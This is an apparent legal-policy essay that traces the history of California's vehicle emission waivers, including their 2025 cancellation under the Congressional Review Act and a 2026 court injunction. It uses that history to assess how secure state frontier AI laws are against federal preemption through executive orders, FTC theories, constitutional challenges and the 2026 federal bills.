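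Officials of both parties approved nearly everything California asked for. The Congressional Research Service counts more than 100 requests since 1967, including requests about off-road engines and requests to confirm that an amended rule fell under an existing waiver. It lists one denial and one withdrawal, and both concerned greenhouse gases from cars. (The record is a little less clean than that, since Raether notes that the EPA has also delayed decisions and occasionally refused part of a request.)

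### The greenhouse gas waiver

| Date | President | Decision | Standards affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | George W. Bush | Denial | Greenhouse gas limits from model year 2009 |
| July 2009 | Barack Obama | Grant | The same limits |
| January 2013 | Barack Obama | Grant | Advanced Clean Cars I: greenhouse gas limits and zero-emission sales quotas through model year 2025 |
| September 2019 | Donald Trump | Withdrawal | Advanced Clean Cars I, for model years 2021 to 2025 |
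| March 2022 | Joe Biden | Restoration | Advanced Clean Cars I |
| January 2025 | Joe Biden | Grant | Advanced Clean Cars II, from model year 2026 |
| June 2025 | Donald Trump | Cancellation by Congress | Advanced Clean Cars II |

In July 2002, California enacted its first greenhouse gas law for cars, known as the Pavley law after its author, Assemblymember Fran Pavley. It required the California Air Resources Board to achieve the "maximum feasible and cost-effective reduction" in greenhouse gases from passenger vehicles, starting with model year 2009. The board adopted standards in September 2004 and asked for a waiver in December 2005.

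The EPA took two years to answer the waiver request. On December 19, 2007, its administrator announced that he would deny it, and the formal decision followed on March 6, 2008. *Clean Air Act*, a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the EPA had never before denied a waiver outright or used the ground about "compelling and extraordinary conditions."

Most of the argument since then has been about the phrase "such State standards" in that ground. The phrase could mean California's vehicle program as a whole, in which case California passes easily because it still has some of the dirtiest air in the country. Or it could mean the particular standards in the request, and California would then have to show that something about the state requires greenhouse gas limits.

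The EPA's reading of the law has changed with the presidency. In 2008 it considered only the greenhouse gas standards and rejected them because the gases spread evenly around the globe. In 2009 it called it the "better approach" to consider the whole program. In its 2019 withdrawal, the EPA went back to judging the standards at issue and required a "particular nexus" between a state's own pollution problem and its vehicles. It added that California's limits would not "meaningfully" reduce a global problem.

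In 2022 the EPA returned to considering whether California needed its program as a whole. It reasoned that Section 209(b) has California judge its standards in the aggregate, so the EPA should judge the need for them in the same way. The agency also argued that California would pass the narrower test, because climate change is bringing the state record fires, heat and water shortages, and because a car with no exhaust also emits no smog-forming gases. In response to the objection that one state cannot solve climate change, the EPA said California was entitled to pursue an "incremental, directional improvement."

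The whole-program reading fits the statute better, mainly because of the 1977 wording. But its opponents are right that Congress made the exception for a local problem, and that this reading makes the second ground for refusal almost useless as long as Los Angeles has smog.

Opponents of state AI laws argue similarly that a catastrophe caused by AI would be a national problem. That argument may persuade members of Congress, but it is weaker as a legal objection to the laws, because no statute requires California to prove a need particular to the state before it regulates AI.

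The 2019 withdrawal also had a basis outside the Clean Air Act. A 1975 energy law bars states from adopting laws "related to" federal fuel economy standards. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide, so a limit on carbon dioxide per mile is in practice a limit on gasoline per mile. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency in charge of fuel economy, concluded that the 1975 law had voided California's greenhouse gas limits and zero-emission car quotas from the start. Two federal trial courts had earlier rejected the same argument.

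The traffic safety agency repealed its 2019 rule in December 2021, partly because it decided that Congress had never given it the power to issue binding rules on the question. A later administration could raise the argument again. So a state with clear permission under one federal statute may still have to defend its rules against a challenge under another.

The 2019 decision also stopped fourteen other states and the District of Columbia from enforcing the greenhouse gas standards they had adopted from California. Twelve of those states also lost their zero-emission vehicle quotas. The EPA further announced that Section 177 did not cover greenhouse gases, so other states could not have adopted California's greenhouse gas standards even if California received a new waiver. The agency dropped that position in 2022.

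Neither decision against California lasted long, and each ended with a new agency decision under a new administration. The denial stood for 16 months after the EPA published it, although California had already waited more than two years for an answer before publication. The withdrawal was in effect for about 28 months, during which several carmakers followed weaker voluntary agreements with California.

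The Obama administration did more than restore the waiver. It agreed with California and the carmakers on a national program that let a company build one fleet for the whole country. California accepted cars that met the federal greenhouse gas standards as meeting its own, and carmakers dropped their lawsuit against the state. For several years, then, the most important effect of California's power was on federal policy.

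### *Ohio v. EPA* and *Diamond Alternative Energy*

Ohio, 16 other states, and companies that make and sell fuel challenged the 2022 restoration in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The states relied on the equal sovereignty argument against Section 209(b). The court rejected that argument in *Ohio v. EPA* in April 2024, holding that Congress does not have to treat all states alike when it regulates interstate commerce.

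The challengers also argued that the Clean Air Act does not let California regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The court did not decide this, because it found that they lacked standing, the right to bring a case. To have standing, challengers must show that winning would probably help them. The waiver ran only through model year 2025, and the court saw no evidence that carmakers would change their plans in the time left.

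The Supreme Court agreed to review only standing, which left the ruling on the equality of the states in place. In June 2025, in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA*, it held 7 to 2 that the fuel companies could sue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that rules meant to put more electric cars on the road will normally reduce gasoline sales, and that removing the rules would probably restore some of those sales. If carmakers were going to build the same cars anyway, California would have had little reason to defend the rules.

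The decision did not settle whether the EPA may grant California a waiver for greenhouse gas standards. More than 17 years after the agency first refused one, no appeals court had answered that question, because presidents changed federal policy before the courts reached it or the courts found that the challengers lacked standing. California's power over greenhouse gases has therefore depended more on politics than on court rulings, but fuel companies can now sue to have the question decided.

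### How Congress canceled three waivers

On the first day of his second term, Trump ordered officials to end waivers that limit sales of gasoline cars. Using the Congressional Review Act was faster than having the EPA withdraw the waivers, and harder to reverse. The EPA's withdrawal in 2019 had taken 13 months from proposal to final rule and drawn lawsuits, and the next administration undid it.

Under this 1996 law, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) before the rule can take effect. Congress then has about 60 days of session to pass a resolution canceling the rule. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so it needs only a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. If the president signs the resolution, the rule has no force.

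The clock starts only when the agency submits the rule. The EPA had never submitted a California waiver, because it did not regard waivers as rules. Jenner & Block's *California Vehicle Waiver* (2025) notes that the agency also took this position during Trump's first term. If a waiver was a rule, the EPA could start the clock at any time by submitting it, even years after granting it.

The administration and its allies in Congress then took these steps in 2025:

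1. On February 19 the EPA sent Congress three waivers that it had granted under Biden. One was for Advanced Clean Cars II, which would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars in California by 2035. Another covered rising quotas for zero-emission trucks, and the third a limit on nitrogen oxides from heavy vehicles.
2. On March 6 GAO told three Democratic senators that waivers were not rules under the act.
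3. On April 4 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its procedures, came to the same conclusion, as Legal Planet's *Senate Parliamentarian Confirms that California Waivers Are Not Subject to the Congressional* (2025) reported.
4. The House passed all three resolutions on April 30 and May 1.
5. The Senate voted by simple majority to treat the resolutions as eligible for the fast procedure. It passed them on May 22, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).
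6. Trump signed them on June 12.

The parliamentarian and GAO could only advise the Senate. A majority can overrule the parliamentarian, and the Senate is not required to follow GAO on what counts as a rule, although it generally has.

GAO had already explained its reasoning in *Environmental Protection Agency—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2023), a decision about the waiver that the EPA restored in 2022. Federal law divides most agency decisions into rules, which set general policy for the future, and orders, which settle particular cases on their facts. Orders include licenses, which the law defines to include an exemption or "other form of permission." GAO classed the waiver as an order because a waiver gives one state permission to enforce one set of standards, after a hearing about those standards, and takes effect at once.

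It also argued that a waiver, even if it were a rule, would apply to a single named party, and the Congressional Review Act exempts such rules.

GAO's *Observations Regarding the Environmental Protection Agency’s Submission of Notices of Decision* (2025) applied the same reasoning to the three Biden waivers. The EPA had now submitted the three notices as rules, although it had written in each one that the act did not apply. When GAO asked the agency to explain, the EPA sent the notices again with more details but no explanation.

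GAO also noted that two of the notices only announced decisions set out in separate documents, which the EPA had not sent to Congress. GAO thought it was unclear how canceling an announcement would affect the waiver it announced.

Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chaired the environment committee, replied in Axios' *GOP may seek California reg repeal* (2025) that whatever an agency sends to Congress as a rule is a rule. A writer on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog argued that GAO had ignored Section 177, through which a waiver can govern car sales in many states, and the EPA's own practice of calling waivers "nationally applicable." A week after Trump signed the resolutions, the White House Office of Management and Budget was still making the legal case for them in its *CA Waiver Letter to GAO* (2025).

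The point about Section 177 is fair, because a decision that can shape two-fifths of the American car market doesn't look much like an ordinary license. But the waiver itself binds nobody outside California, since other states have to choose to copy the standards, and GAO's account fits the statutory definitions more closely. Capito's reply is legally weaker, because it would let an agency expose almost any past decision to a simple majority vote by relabeling it, but a Senate majority acted on it.

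### Why a resolution is harder to undo

When the EPA withdraws a waiver, a later EPA can restore it. But after Congress cancels a rule, the agency may not adopt another that is "substantially the same," as Legal Planet's *Congress Lacks Authority to Review California’s Car Waiver* (2025) explains. Only a new act of Congress can lift that bar. The Senate needed only a simple majority to cancel the waivers, but restoring them would normally take 60 votes because senators can filibuster a new act.

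The reach of the bar is uncertain because courts have said very little about what counts as substantially the same. It applies to the EPA, not to California, and Section 209(b) is still law, so California could write new standards with different quotas and dates and ask a friendlier administration to approve them. Opponents would certainly sue, and since *Diamond Alternative Energy* the fuel companies would have little trouble establishing standing. The resolutions probably do not block California permanently, but they make it much riskier to plan a factory or a model line around anything the state adopts next.

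California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions. That case was still pending in November 2026, 17 months later. In the meantime California could not enforce the three sets of standards.

### The four older waivers and the 2026 injunction

On June 12, 2026, a year to the day after Trump signed the first resolutions, the EPA announced that it was sending Congress four more waivers (Holland & Knight, 2026). It had granted them between 2009 and 2024 for standards on cars, trucks and lawn and garden equipment. The EPA argued that earlier administrations had denied Congress its chance to review the waivers, and that the waivers had national effects because other states could adopt the same standards (DieselNet, *US EPA sends four California waivers to Congress for potential repeal*).

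A waiver from 2009 is hardly a recent rule, and the same theory would let the EPA submit any waiver it had granted since the act passed in 1996. Treating waivers as rules would also mean that California had enforced standards for decades under waivers that had never legally taken effect, because rules cannot take effect until an agency submits them.

California sued again, this time before Congress could vote. The EPA responded that the suit was futile because the Congressional Review Act does not let courts review such matters, according to Law360's *EPA Says Calif. Can't Stop Congress From Reviewing Waivers*. The act does broadly bar judicial review.

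Judge Beryl Howell of the federal trial court in Washington seemed torn at a hearing on August 19. Guillén reported that she worried about agencies deciding "willy-nilly" what is a rule and what is an order, but also doubted whether she could hear the case (*Judge mulls California challenge to Trump’s air waiver rollback*, 2026).

On September 2, the judge granted California a preliminary injunction, a temporary order based on a finding that the state would probably win. She ordered the EPA to do everything in its control to restore the situation that existed before June. *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress* (Mindock, 2026) describes how she dealt with the bar on judicial review. She found that the EPA's old and new positions were "irreconcilable." Either the agency had made a new decision when it reclassified the waivers, which a court could review,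 or its administrator, Lee Zeldin, had mislabeled them in his reports to Congress.

The judge wrote that the EPA, in trying to avoid both conclusions, had asked her to "engage in Orwellian doublethink" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The agency could not tell Congress that the waivers were rules and then ignore the consequences of calling them that.

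Howell's order applied to the EPA and its paperwork and did not restrict Congress. It probably could not have worked otherwise, since courts are very reluctant to interfere with a vote in Congress. That reluctance also explains why the second lawsuit got further than the first. By the time California sued in 2025, Congress had passed the measure and the president had signed it, so the state was asking a court to set aside an enacted law.

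The judge ruled against the EPA again on September 11, over California rules for ocean-going ships and harbor craft that the agency had sent to Congress in July. The House was preparing to vote on those rules anyway, according to *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026). The administration appealed the September 2 injunction on September 15.

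Most recently, on November 4, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling. They argued that Howell had taken over Congress's authority to run its own procedures, despite an express restriction in the statute. But Shepardson (2026) reported in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* that the Senate had not voted on any of the four waivers and had effectively run out of time under its rules. The preliminary order had in practice saved the waivers for 2026, whatever the appeals court decides.

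### How secure the power has been

Before 2025, opponents of California's standards had tried to change the law through ordinary legislation and failed. In September 2023 the House voted 222 to 190 to forbid waivers for rules that limit sales of gasoline cars, but the Senate never took up the bill. Another bill, introduced in March 2025, would have repealed California's power altogether. Bills like these need 60 votes in the Senate. The waiver lasted a long time because of that threshold and because each new administration could easily reverse the last one.

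The 2025 resolutions needed only a majority, and the next president cannot simply reverse them. Section 209(b) gave California the same power over new cars in May 2025 as it had in 2013, but most senators had become willing to set aside advice that the Senate had usually followed.

The Constitution gives California little protection against losing its waiver. In *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot issue direct orders to state legislatures. Raether concluded that, on the most straightforward reading of the case, taking away the waiver does not violate that principle. Congress may regulate private companies and displace conflicting state laws, as the Clean Air Act does with carmakers. She thinks the distinction between commanding states and regulating companies is too formal for a program that federal and state officials have run together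 for decades, but that is an argument for changing the doctrine.

A state that needs federal approval for its rules can also lose them without a formal denial. In January 2025, a week before Trump took office, California withdrew its requests for approval of its rules on truck fleets and locomotives. The Biden EPA had not acted on them, and the incoming administration was very unlikely to approve them. The truck rules would have required all new medium and heavy trucks sold in the state to be zero-emission from model year 2036.

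California's power to set vehicle emission standards survived two unfriendly administrations, and during the first the state had to wait for federal permission it had never used for this purpose before. So a state can outlast a president who opposes it. It has a much harder time when the president and Congress act together, even if the Senate parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office both think the law is on the state's side.

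State AI laws need no waiver, and the Congressional Review Act cannot be used against them because it applies only to federal agency actions. To override them, Congress would have to pass a statute, which would ordinarily need 60 votes in the Senate. That threshold offers real protection, but it also kept Section 209(b) intact only until 2025, when a Senate majority found a procedure that did not require 60 votes.

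## The legal footing of state AI laws and the federal attempts to displace them

No federal statute forbids states to regulate frontier AI, so California, New York and Illinois could pass their laws without federal permission. They acted under every state's general power to protect its residents, which means a hostile administration has no waiver to refuse or withdraw.

California can cite Section 209(b) of the Clean Air Act to defend its car standards, but no similar statute protects state laws on frontier AI. Congress could override those laws with one clause in an unrelated bill.

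Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to displace state AI laws, and the Trump administration has since tried other means. By December 2026 none of these attempts had voided a state AI law, although federal pressure had probably helped to weaken one and keep others from passing.

### Two attempts in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending measures. Hung identifies the moratorium as Section 43201(c). Republicans put the moratorium in that bill because the Senate can pass a budget package by simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation.

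Reconciliation can be used only for provisions with a real effect on the federal budget, and a plain ban on state laws has none. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on new federal money for broadband. A state could have kept its AI laws by turning down the money, so the Senate version was milder than the House one. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter, five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Cruz himself voted to remove it, which supports Alvarez's warning against treating the 99 votes as a count of senators who oppose any ban.

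The same Senate had canceled California's car waivers by simple majority less than six weeks earlier. The result probably differed in part because Republican states had more to lose on AI. The states that copied California's car standards were mostly Democratic, but states run by both parties had passed AI laws on subjects such as deepfakes. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the moratorium's opponents included state lawmakers, attorneys general and some congressional Republicans.

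In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump endorsed the idea a day after the news broke, according to the Center for American Progress. He wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Other Republicans objected to using the defense bill. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that supporters were "looking at other places" to pass the measure (Belanger 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

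### Executive Order 14365

Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal officials these instructions:

- The attorney general must create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with a law on the list become ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."
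- Other agencies must consider withholding discretionary grants from states that have such laws, unless the state signs an agreement not to enforce them while it receives the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.
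- White House advisers must draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft may not override state laws on child safety or on the state's own use of AI.

None of these instructions overrides a state law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal laws and treaties, not to executive orders. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the people who work for him, and it can bind anyone else only if Congress or the Constitution has given him that power.

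The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had directed state courts, in a memorandum, to follow an international court's ruling about Mexican citizens on death row. The justices held that the memorandum could not override Texas's procedural rules, even though Bush was trying to honor a treaty. Trump's AI order does not implement a treaty, and it requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law."

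A federal agency can preempt state law with a binding regulation, as the airbag rule did in *Geier*, but only on a subject that Congress has given it. Congress has not authorized any agency to regulate frontier AI safety. The FCC's standard would come closest to SB 53, since both concern what developers must report and disclose. But the FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and a court would probably doubt that this includes training and testing AI models.

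The broadband condition works differently, because a state that gives in to it repeals or shelves its own law. The condition is also legally doubtful, because courts require Congress to state grant conditions clearly, and Congress wrote nothing about AI laws when it created the broadband program in 2021. But legislators have to vote on a bill long before a court could rule on the condition.

Federal pressure has affected AI bills in two Republican-led states. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee legislators gutted a frontier AI bill after the White House intervened. Missouri risked losing $900 million in broadband funding over a bill on AI liability. The administration let bills to protect children from companion chatbots go ahead and concentrated on opposing safety requirements like California's.

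The order had less success elsewhere. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in the same month as the order, and Illinois passed its law the following year. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI. The order has worked mainly as pressure within the president's own party, but that pressure still makes it harder for frontier AI laws to spread beyond Democratic states.

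Trump had used a similar approach on climate. In April 2025 he ordered the attorney general to act against state climate laws, and within a month the Justice Department had sued Hawaii, Michigan, New York and Vermont.

### The March framework and the trade commission's statement

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on March 20, 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard," repeating a phrase from the executive order. The framework is a recommendation with no legal force, and Congress has not enacted it.

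On July 1, almost four months after the order's deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. According to the statement, a state that makes a developer alter a model's accurate answers is forcing the developer to deceive its users. The statement concludes that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

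The argument has several weaknesses. A policy statement sets out how an agency reads the law, but it doesn't have the force of a regulation. The FTC Act contains no clause preempting state law, and states have long enforced their own consumer protection statutes alongside it. Butler's group, EPIC, said in its comments to the commission that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Courts would also have to accept that a model's output is "truthful", which is hard to define when the output is a score for a job applicant.

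Even if courts accepted the theory, it would barely affect SB 53 or its counterparts, because none of them requires developers to change a model's answers. As of the end of November 2026, the statement was still a proposal.

### Colorado and Minnesota

The FTC singled out a Colorado law, but Sequeira (2026) noted in July, in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, that the state had already repealed the rules at the center of the federal complaint.

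Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and it required the companies that build or use them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. In August 2025 they postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

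The executive order then named Colorado's law as one that might force AI models to "produce false results." xAI and the Justice Department both sued to stop the law. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast quotes EPIC's criticism that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements."

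The lawsuits only partly explain why Colorado changed its AI law. The governor had wanted changes for two years, local businesses had lobbied for them, and the legislature had already postponed the law before Trump's order. The suits probably made the original version harder to defend, and they added a deadline. But they set no precedent and left open whether the original law was constitutional, so the only lesson other states can draw is a political one about passing a law that their own governor dislikes.

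Minnesota chose to defend its legislature's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary images of people into realistic nude ones. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI sued on July 27, 2026, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment, and asked for an emergency order two days later. The law was to take effect on August 1.

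The judge refused the emergency order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, which suggested it faced no urgent harm. The judge also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state. xAI appealed the same day.

This win was narrow because the judge did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. But the ruling also matters for challenges to the New York and Illinois frontier laws, which take effect on January 1, 2027. Both have been on the books for months, so a developer that waited until late December to ask for an emergency order blocking them could expect the same objection.

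No one appears to have sued over any of the three frontier laws. The closest case may be another xAI suit, filed in December 2025 against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Frontier developers have less reason to sue over SB 53. The law requires documents that most of them were already publishing, and a company that challenged it would have to explain to customers why it didn't want to describe its safety practices.

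### Rules that reach across state lines

The executive order accuses some state AI laws of regulating "beyond State borders." This is a dormant Commerce Clause argument, and its main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the 2023 case on California's pork law that Frazier tried to distinguish. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, but the state produces almost none of it, so farmers elsewhere had to make nearly all the changes.

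Without claiming that California favored its own farmers, the producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in his opinion that many ordinary state laws, including environmental ones, affect how people behave elsewhere.

The producers also argued that the burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighed any benefit to California, but lost 5 to 4. Five justices, including one who voted for California, thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden. Six justices wanted courts to keep weighing burdens against benefits. A challenger with better facts could therefore win on this claim.

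The frontier AI laws would be poor targets for that challenge. They apply equally to developers inside and outside the state, and because so many of the largest developers are in California, SB 53 mostly burdens the state's own industry. Writing a framework and reporting incidents cost little compared with training a frontier model. A state law that blocked a model's release would be much more vulnerable, since a company might have to withhold the model nationwide or build another version.

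Climate law offers a closer precedent than the pork case. California's low-carbon fuel standard scores each fuel on its emissions from production to use, so ethanol from a coal-powered plant in the Midwest scores worse than ethanol from a cleaner plant. Ethanol producers called this an attempt to regulate factories in Iowa and Nebraska. In *Rocky Mountain Farmers Union v. Corey* (2013), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that California may consider how a fuel was made when it regulates fuel sold in the state, and that doing so does not control production elsewhere.

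A state can make the same argument about how a company trains and tests a model that it offers to the state's residents. The argument is weaker for models that companies use only internally. New York requires a developer to report on risks from internal use, even if the model is used only in a San Francisco office. The developer would still do business in New York, and the state could argue that the harm from an escaped model or a cyberattack would not stay in California. But the laws depart furthest from *Corey* here, because that case involved a product sold in the regulating state.

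Congress can change this by passing a law that preempts state rules. Bullock points to *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), another California pork case. The state had barred slaughterhouses from selling meat from animals that could not walk, and the Supreme Court struck down the rule because a federal meat inspection law barred states from adding their own requirements. California won the other pork case, where Congress had not legislated on the issue.

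### Compelled speech and California's climate disclosure laws

The First Amendment probably threatens the frontier laws more than the Commerce Clause does, because it limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts are lenient toward laws that make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, as on a warning label. They are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion or take a side in a public dispute.

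Two California climate laws have tested what states can legally require of companies. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, eventually including those of their suppliers and customers. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in the frontier AI laws, to report every two years on how climate change threatens their finances and what they are doing about it. Both laws apply to any company above the revenue threshold that does business in California.

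The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in January 2024. In February 2025, a federal trial judge dismissed their claims that federal law preempted the two state laws and that the laws regulated activity beyond the state's borders, but he let the free speech claim continue. That August, he declined to block either law because he regarded the reports they require as commercial speech and thought the laws would probably survive.

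In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 while the appeal was under way but left SB 253 in place, without explaining the difference. One plausible explanation is that SB 253 requires companies to report numbers they can calculate, while SB 261 requires them to make a judgment about future risks. The court heard arguments in January 2026.

If so, SB 53 is on weaker legal ground, because a frontier AI framework also includes a company's judgment about future dangers. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit had already ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and treat subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The court reasoned that the law forced companies to state opinions on politically charged questions.

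California can reasonably answer a free speech challenge by arguing that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own definitions and thresholds, and requires an accurate account of the developer's own practices. Whether an AI model can help make a nerve agent is also a more technical question than whether a post is hateful. Incident reports should be easier to defend than published frameworks, because they go to a state agency and regulators in many industries collect similar reports. If courts strike down part of the frontier laws on free speech grounds, it will most likely be the requirement to publish a framework.

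Two facts limit the damage such a loss could do. First, a Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, so the same duty could survive there. Second, the First Amendment also applies to Congress, so a company that persuaded the courts to strike down California's transparency rules would also weaken the federal bills, which contain very similar ones.

### The federal bills of 2026

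| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Main federal requirements and powers |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Overrides laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Published frameworks, outside assessments, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Bars "new substantive obligations" on developers in three subject areas, with no end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders to suspend a model |
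| Senate draft, September | Overrides state AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |
| Trahan's revision, November | Keeps state laws that are more protective than the federal one | Evaluators inside the largest labs, orders to correct or pause a model |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from the office of Trahan, a sponsor of the June draft, used the milder term "federalized" for the three frontier laws but listed California's AB 2013 as preempted. The bill itself made no such distinction. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum.

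Obernolte and Trahan responded with the narrower *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could keep general laws that do not target developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules for their own purchases of AI. The whistleblower sections of the California and Illinois laws would probably survive too, because they fall outside the three areas.

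The word "new" could mean obligations that a state creates after the act passes, which would leave SB 53 in force, or any obligation beyond those in the act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports the second reading, because it says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. But courts start with the text of a statute and give a sponsor's summary little weight if they find the text clear.

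In exchange, the bill would create more federal oversight than any state has created. The largest developers would have to hire an organization licensed by the Commerce Department to assess whether they reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough that its expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. In Illinois, an auditor checks only controls and compliance. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and disobeying would carry fines of up to $10 million a day. State attorneys general could sue under the federal rules for some violations, but not while the US attorney general was pursuing the same ones.

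The bill also covers some companies that the main duties in the state laws miss. A developer with $100 million in revenue over three years would count as large if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time. The state laws' main duties depend only on annual revenue, so they don't apply to a well-funded startup with few customers.

Section 9's biggest drawback is that it has no end date, while the June draft's preemption would have expired after three years. The emergency power is discretionary, so a secretary who thought the risks exaggerated could leave it unused, and states would still be barred from filling the gap. Similarly, the 1967 ban on state car standards has outlasted federal limits on cars' greenhouse gases.

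Senate negotiators went further and discussed a federal power to block a model's release. As Stan reported, Senators Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks in September, and companies could have challenged a block in federal court. Cruz's role is notable because he had written the 2025 funding condition a year earlier. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, and no text had appeared by mid-September.

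Trahan changed her position on state laws after the November midterm elections. On November 19 she published a revised outline that calls for "floor preemption," Broadband Breakfast reported. State laws that protect people more than the federal act would remain in force, and weaker ones would be preempted. This resembles how the Clean Air Act treats factories and is close to what Bonta and Alvarez wanted.

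If federal law sets a floor that states may exceed, someone must decide which law is more protective. Illinois might require faster incident reports than the federal act but a less thorough audit. For cars, the Clean Air Act lets California judge its own standards "in the aggregate," subject to limited EPA review. If Congress gave the same decision to the Commerce Department, states would need something like a waiver for AI, which would be vulnerable to changes of administration, as California's car rules have been since 2008. Courts would take longer to decide, but a new administration would find their rulings harder to reverse.

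A floor also lacks the uniformity that drew supporters from both parties to the bill. Representative Scott Peters of California, a Democratic cosponsor, praised the July version for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

### What the new Congress can and cannot do

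Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate (Trahan, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027, and every bill that has not passed by then expires. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

The change makes a bare moratorium very unlikely after January, because the majority party controls which bills reach a vote. But Democrats still can't enact a federal floor on their own, since they would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and then Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Jung argued in June that preemption would require compromise between the parties. After the election, a federal law protecting state laws would require it too, and the state laws stay in force while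 the parties disagree.

Democrats are also divided. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that in June some wanted a compromise with Republicans and others wanted sweeping regulation. House Democrats' own AI commission objected that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment," as Bullock notes. Some Democrats might still accept a federal ceiling on state rules if the federal rules were strong enough. Then the states could lose their power to legislate on frontier AI to a Congress that broadly shares their aims.

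Meanwhile, states are adding to the AI rules that a federal law would have to displace. Trahan reports that California will soon certify the independent evaluators who work with frontier developers, and that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. Section 9(b) of Trahan's July bill would have stopped states from requiring developers to hire such evaluators. It might still have let states certify them, because it barred only obligations on developers.

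As of early December 2026, all three frontier laws stand. The Trump administration cannot cancel them, but whatever Congress does, it can still sue states through the Justice Department's task force and make the laws costly to keep by threatening state funding.

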